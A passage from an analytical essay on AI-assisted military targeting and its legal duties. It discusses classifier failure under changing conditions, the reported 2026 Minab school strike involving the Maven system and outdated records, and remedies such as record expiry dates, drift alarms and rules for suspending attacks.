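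Abstention should help here, provided the system can detect unfamiliar images and decline to classify them. Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on photographs degraded by software to varying degrees, and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. As the degradation increased, the systems' accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what an ideal ranking could achieve. Abstaining no longer separated easy cases from hard ones, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". The researchers advise against relying on abstention without either a more robust ranking or a separate way to detect the shift.

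### When civilians start to behave like fighters

In an earlier example, changing phones every few months was three times as common among militants as among civilians. Suppose the same is true of changing addresses often, and that the two signs are independent, so that showing both multiplies the odds of being a militant by nine. Then the army bombs the area, families flee, and civilians change phones and addresses as often as militants do, so neither sign is evidence any longer. If a man shows both signs and the classifier still scores him at 0.90, his real odds of being a militant are 1 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, a probability of 50 per cent.

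More civilians also show the signs after the bombing. If the share of 10,000 civilians who show both rises from 2 per cent to 18 per cent, the number who do rises from 200 to 1,800. Staff might notice the sudden increase in high scores, but a commander who wants more targets could mistake it for success.

Meaning can also change without any visible change in the inputs. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some of the models' confident, correct answers into errors. They left the requests unchanged, so comparing old requests with new ones could not reveal the problem. When 5 per cent of these answers had become wrong, new labels restored precision to 91.3 per cent, but the models then answered only 51.7 per cent of requests. At 10 per cent, no setting passed the test in any run, so the models answered nothing.

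The researchers also tried to detect the change while the system was in use. Their monitor tracked two signals at 40 checkpoints and obtained labels for 5 per cent of the traffic. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5 per cent change only 11.3 per cent of the time. For a digital assistant, an undetected change of this size means that some requests are misdirected. If a targeting system's precision fell from 99 to 96.5 per cent, the number of civilians on a list of 1,000 people would rise from 10 to 35.

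### What theory can promise about unfamiliar conditions

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a system that imitates an expert and whose environment may change in any way. If the new environment shares no situations with the old one, the system cannot learn what the expert would do there, even from unlimited training data. It then has to stop if it must not do much worse than the expert.

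Their method uses several rules that fit the training data equally well. The system follows one of them as long as the others agree, and stops at the first disagreement. Suppose that in the training district every enemy pickup had a covered bed and visited a certain depot, while no civilian pickup did either. A rule based on covers and a rule based on the depot would fit that data equally well. In the next district it rains, and farmers cover their pickups too. The two rules disagree about the farmers' pickups, so the system makes no decision about them. During a long rainy season, it may withhold a decision on most pickups in the district.

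The method guarantees that the system rarely stops in the environment where it learned and does little harm before stopping elsewhere, but not that it will be very useful elsewhere. Goel and colleagues point out that a system that always stops is perfectly safe and useless. Their method also needs records of the expert's movements through the new environment, though not of his decisions. Its basic form assumes that the expert would decide the same way in both environments, and the guarantee weakens the more his decisions would differ. The method therefore works better with unfamiliar vehicles than with displaced families whose familiar behaviour has a new explanation.

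The theory does not support a supplier's promise of both a very low error rate and high coverage in any future conflict. Either the supplier has assumed that the new conditions will resemble the old ones, or the system will have to refuse many cases.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. In preliminary findings, US military investigators also held the United States responsible, according to two officials cited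 in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the command running the campaign, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

The school building once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis in Air Force Times. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had its own website. The Guard's navy still used other buildings on the block, which were a lawful target according to Just Security.

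The explanation for the mistake is less certain, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation. In September, Bloomberg cited people involved in the internal review who said that military records still listed the school as a Guard facility, and that Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. It also reported that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The command's specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the team had shrunk from ten people to one.

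Other outlets emphasise different failures. The Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the note because their systems were not connected. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings on the target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence. Both accounts could be true, since software can warn that a record is old without any information about what has changed.

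AI's role in the strike remains disputed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) mentions only AI in its headline, but the findings it reports also include outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. According to Semafor, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

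Reports also differ on what the software did. The Decoder writes that Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise. Even if he is right, the software could have contributed, because a person can approve a target that it proposed from a bad record.

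The legal conclusions are disputed too. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects its reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. The crime of attacking a civilian object requires intent, which is hard to show if the attackers took the school for a naval building. But an attacker can breach the duty to take precautions through carelessness alone. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument is strong, given the website and the visible play area.

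### How an old record defeats a high threshold

The public accounts give no score for the school, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a system gives a building a score of 0.99 because a survey identified it as a naval facility, and 2 per cent of such buildings pass into civilian use each year. After ten years, about 82 per cent are still military. If nobody has checked the building again, the probability that it is a military objective has fallen to about 0.81 (0.99 × 0.82), but the system still displays 0.99.

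Raising the threshold does not prevent errors caused by outdated evidence. A detailed survey from 2013 might justify a score of 0.9999 that a building is a base, even if it became a school in 2016. The score measures how well the survey supports that classification, so no threshold on it can separate buildings that are still bases from those that have changed since the survey. The system needs newer evidence, or at least the date of the evidence it has.

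Agreement between a database entry, an old satellite image and an analyst's summary does not help if all three date from the same survey, because none of them contains information about the present.

### What the US military changed

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of another Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened the rules for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

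These changes address the reported causes fairly directly. Checking public sources could have turned up the school's website, and comparing images could have revealed the wall. But Maven still cannot correct the military's master databases, so an outdated entry could put the same mistaken target on another list unless the people responsible for the database correct it. Judging whether a building is in civilian use is also a classification problem, with its own false positives and false negatives, and the summary gives no error rates for the new tools.

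More warnings will not help if staff can dismiss them as easily as they reportedly did before. According to Allam, the Pentagon's abandoned programme for reducing civilian harm had called for real-time maps of where civilians were. Such maps would have given staff information about a site's current use, which a warning that a record is old does not.

### A system that passes and an attack that breaks the law

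The eight-clause specification set out earlier would not have prevented a mistake like the one in Minab. Imagine that an armed group used a building as a headquarters until last year, when it became a school. The school displays no protected emblem, is not on the no-strike list, and lies inside the area of the current order. The ten-minute limit applies only to vehicles. The system gives the building a score of 0.995 from a satellite image and a database entry, both two years old, and counts them as two sources. An officer records that no further check is feasible.

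Every clause is satisfied, but a drone is circling nearby and could film the playground within minutes. If the officer knows or should know about the drone, he breaches the verification duty by approving the attack without using it. The software cannot detect that the finding he recorded is wrong.

An engineer could and should extend the age limit to buildings. That would close this gap, but not all gaps result from old data. Suppose the system passes its test in May, when 10 per cent of the people and objects it scores are targets. In June most of the fighters withdraw, and the base rate falls to 1 per cent. Something flagged at 0.99 now has a 0.90 probability of being a target, even though every image is fresh. On a strict reading, the system no longer meets clause 5, which requires a calibrated probability, but it passed the test for that clause in May and its certificate is still on file.

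A commander who knows about the withdrawal cannot rely on that certificate. Article 57 requires commanders to do everything feasible in the circumstances of the attack, and a specification records what somebody thought sufficient in earlier circumstances. The commander's approval should therefore state the conditions it covers, such as the region, the season, the sensors and the range of base rates, so that officers can see when those conditions no longer hold.

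### Expiry dates

The simplest defence against old data is to give every record a date after which the system cannot use it to support a flag. The threshold itself helps to determine that date. If a share h of similar sites change to civilian use each year, a site with a probability p at the last check falls below the threshold t after

ln(t / p) / ln(1 − h) years

The table uses a threshold of 0.99.

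| Sites that become civilian each year | Expiry if the last check gave 0.995 | Expiry if it gave 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91 days | 164 days |
| 10% | 17 days | 31 days |
| 50% | under 3 days | under 5 days |

Even when changes of use are rare, a record supports a threshold of 0.99 only for months. The formula assumes that the rate of change is constant and has been estimated. An attacker who does not know the rate should use the highest plausible one, and should stop relying on the record at any sign of change, such as a new wall.

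Rechecking records before they expire takes analysts' time. If records expire after 17 days, a list of 1,000 sites needs about 59 checks a day, or 29 hours of work at half an hour each. Rechecking the whole list just before a campaign would take 50 analysts one ten-hour day, which is feasible for an attacker who chooses when the campaign begins. Expiry also removes some real targets from the list, because clouds may hide a site or the attacker may have no aircraft free to look at it.

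Scores, thresholds and test certificates should expire too. A certificate could lapse after a fixed period, or sooner if the army changes a sensor, moves to a new region or learns that many civilians have fled.

### Fresh labels and alarms

Of the remedies in the table at the start of this section, only new labels work against a change in meaning. Staff have to keep checking random samples of flags and use the results to reset the threshold. In the digital-assistant experiment, this restored precision but roughly halved the number of requests the models answered. In war, the labels may also arrive too late. If staff need three months to investigate enough cases and people's movements change every month, each new threshold will suit conditions that have already passed.

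Alarms can respond sooner. Some compare new inputs with the test data, for example by counting how many people score above 0.9. They need no labels and can react within hours, but they can miss a change in what the inputs mean. Others need labels. Suppose 1,000 flags arrive each week, staff check 50 of them before anyone acts, and the alarm sounds if at least two are wrong. If 0.5 per cent of flags are wrong, it sounds in about 3 per cent of weeks. If the error rate then rises to 3 per cent, it sounds in 44 per cent of weeks. On average, detecting the change takes more than two weeks, during which the system wrongly flags about 67 people or objects.

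An alarm that sounds at a single wrong flag would detect the change in 78 per cent of weeks, but it would also sound in 22 per cent of the weeks in which nothing had changed. Choosing between these alarms involves the same trade-off as choosing a threshold for attack, and the two errors are again unequally harmful. A false alarm pauses the system for a few days, while a missed change can kill people every week until somebody notices it.

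When a record expires or an alarm sounds, the system should automatically withdraw the affected flags and issue no new ones from the same source until a named officer restores that source. To do so, the officer should have to record new evidence about the site or the system. Seniority or a tight schedule should not be enough, since staff reportedly overrode the warnings before the Minab strike to save time.

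This default loses time, and an enemy who learns how the alarm works could also exploit it, using decoys or misleading signals to shut the system down before an offensive. The army would then have to fall back on slower methods. It should train for them, because an army that cannot fight without its targeting software will be tempted to switch off the alarm when it most needs the software.

### When an error becomes apparent

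Conditions can also change after an officer has approved an attack. Under Article 57(2)(b) of the Protocol, an attacker must call off or suspend the attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The text makes no exception for cost or inconvenience. Nobody can recall a shell after firing it, but some weapons, such as newer Tomahawk cruise missiles, can receive new instructions in flight.

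"Apparent" suggests clear evidence, but new information can matter before it is conclusive. Suppose a building has a probability of 0.995 of being a naval facility, and a drone operator then sees children at the gate. If that sight is 50 times as common at schools as at naval facilities, the odds fall from 199 to 1 to about 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. The officer who approved the attack could argue that no error has become apparent, because the building is still probably military. But the attack no longer meets the threshold he used to approve it. Since the drone can keep watching, he should suspend the attack until the threshold is met again.

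Deciding what counts as apparent is harder when one part of an organisation has the information and another carries out the attack. If the reports about the 2019 note are right, an analyst had recorded the changes in Minab years before the strike, but the officers planning it had never seen the note and so could not have cancelled the attack because of it. The state has less excuse, since it could have connected the systems long before the war, although the article does not expressly require it to.

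An armed force can turn part of this duty into a ninth clause. Anyone in the targeting process who finds evidence of an error should be able to suspend the attack, but only the responsible officer should be able to resume it. The software would have to send the suspension to every unit that had received the target. Testers could mark targets as civilian at random moments after approval and measure how long the suspension takes to reach the unit that would fire. The system fails the test if the suspension arrives too late for the unit to stop the attack.

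One error can also cast doubt on other targets. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. If an old record caused that mistake, other targets on the list may have depended on records just as old. Article 57(2)(b) refers to a single attack. But once one such record proves wrong, the verification duty gives the attacker good reason to suspend every attack that depends on similar records until somebody has looked at each site again.
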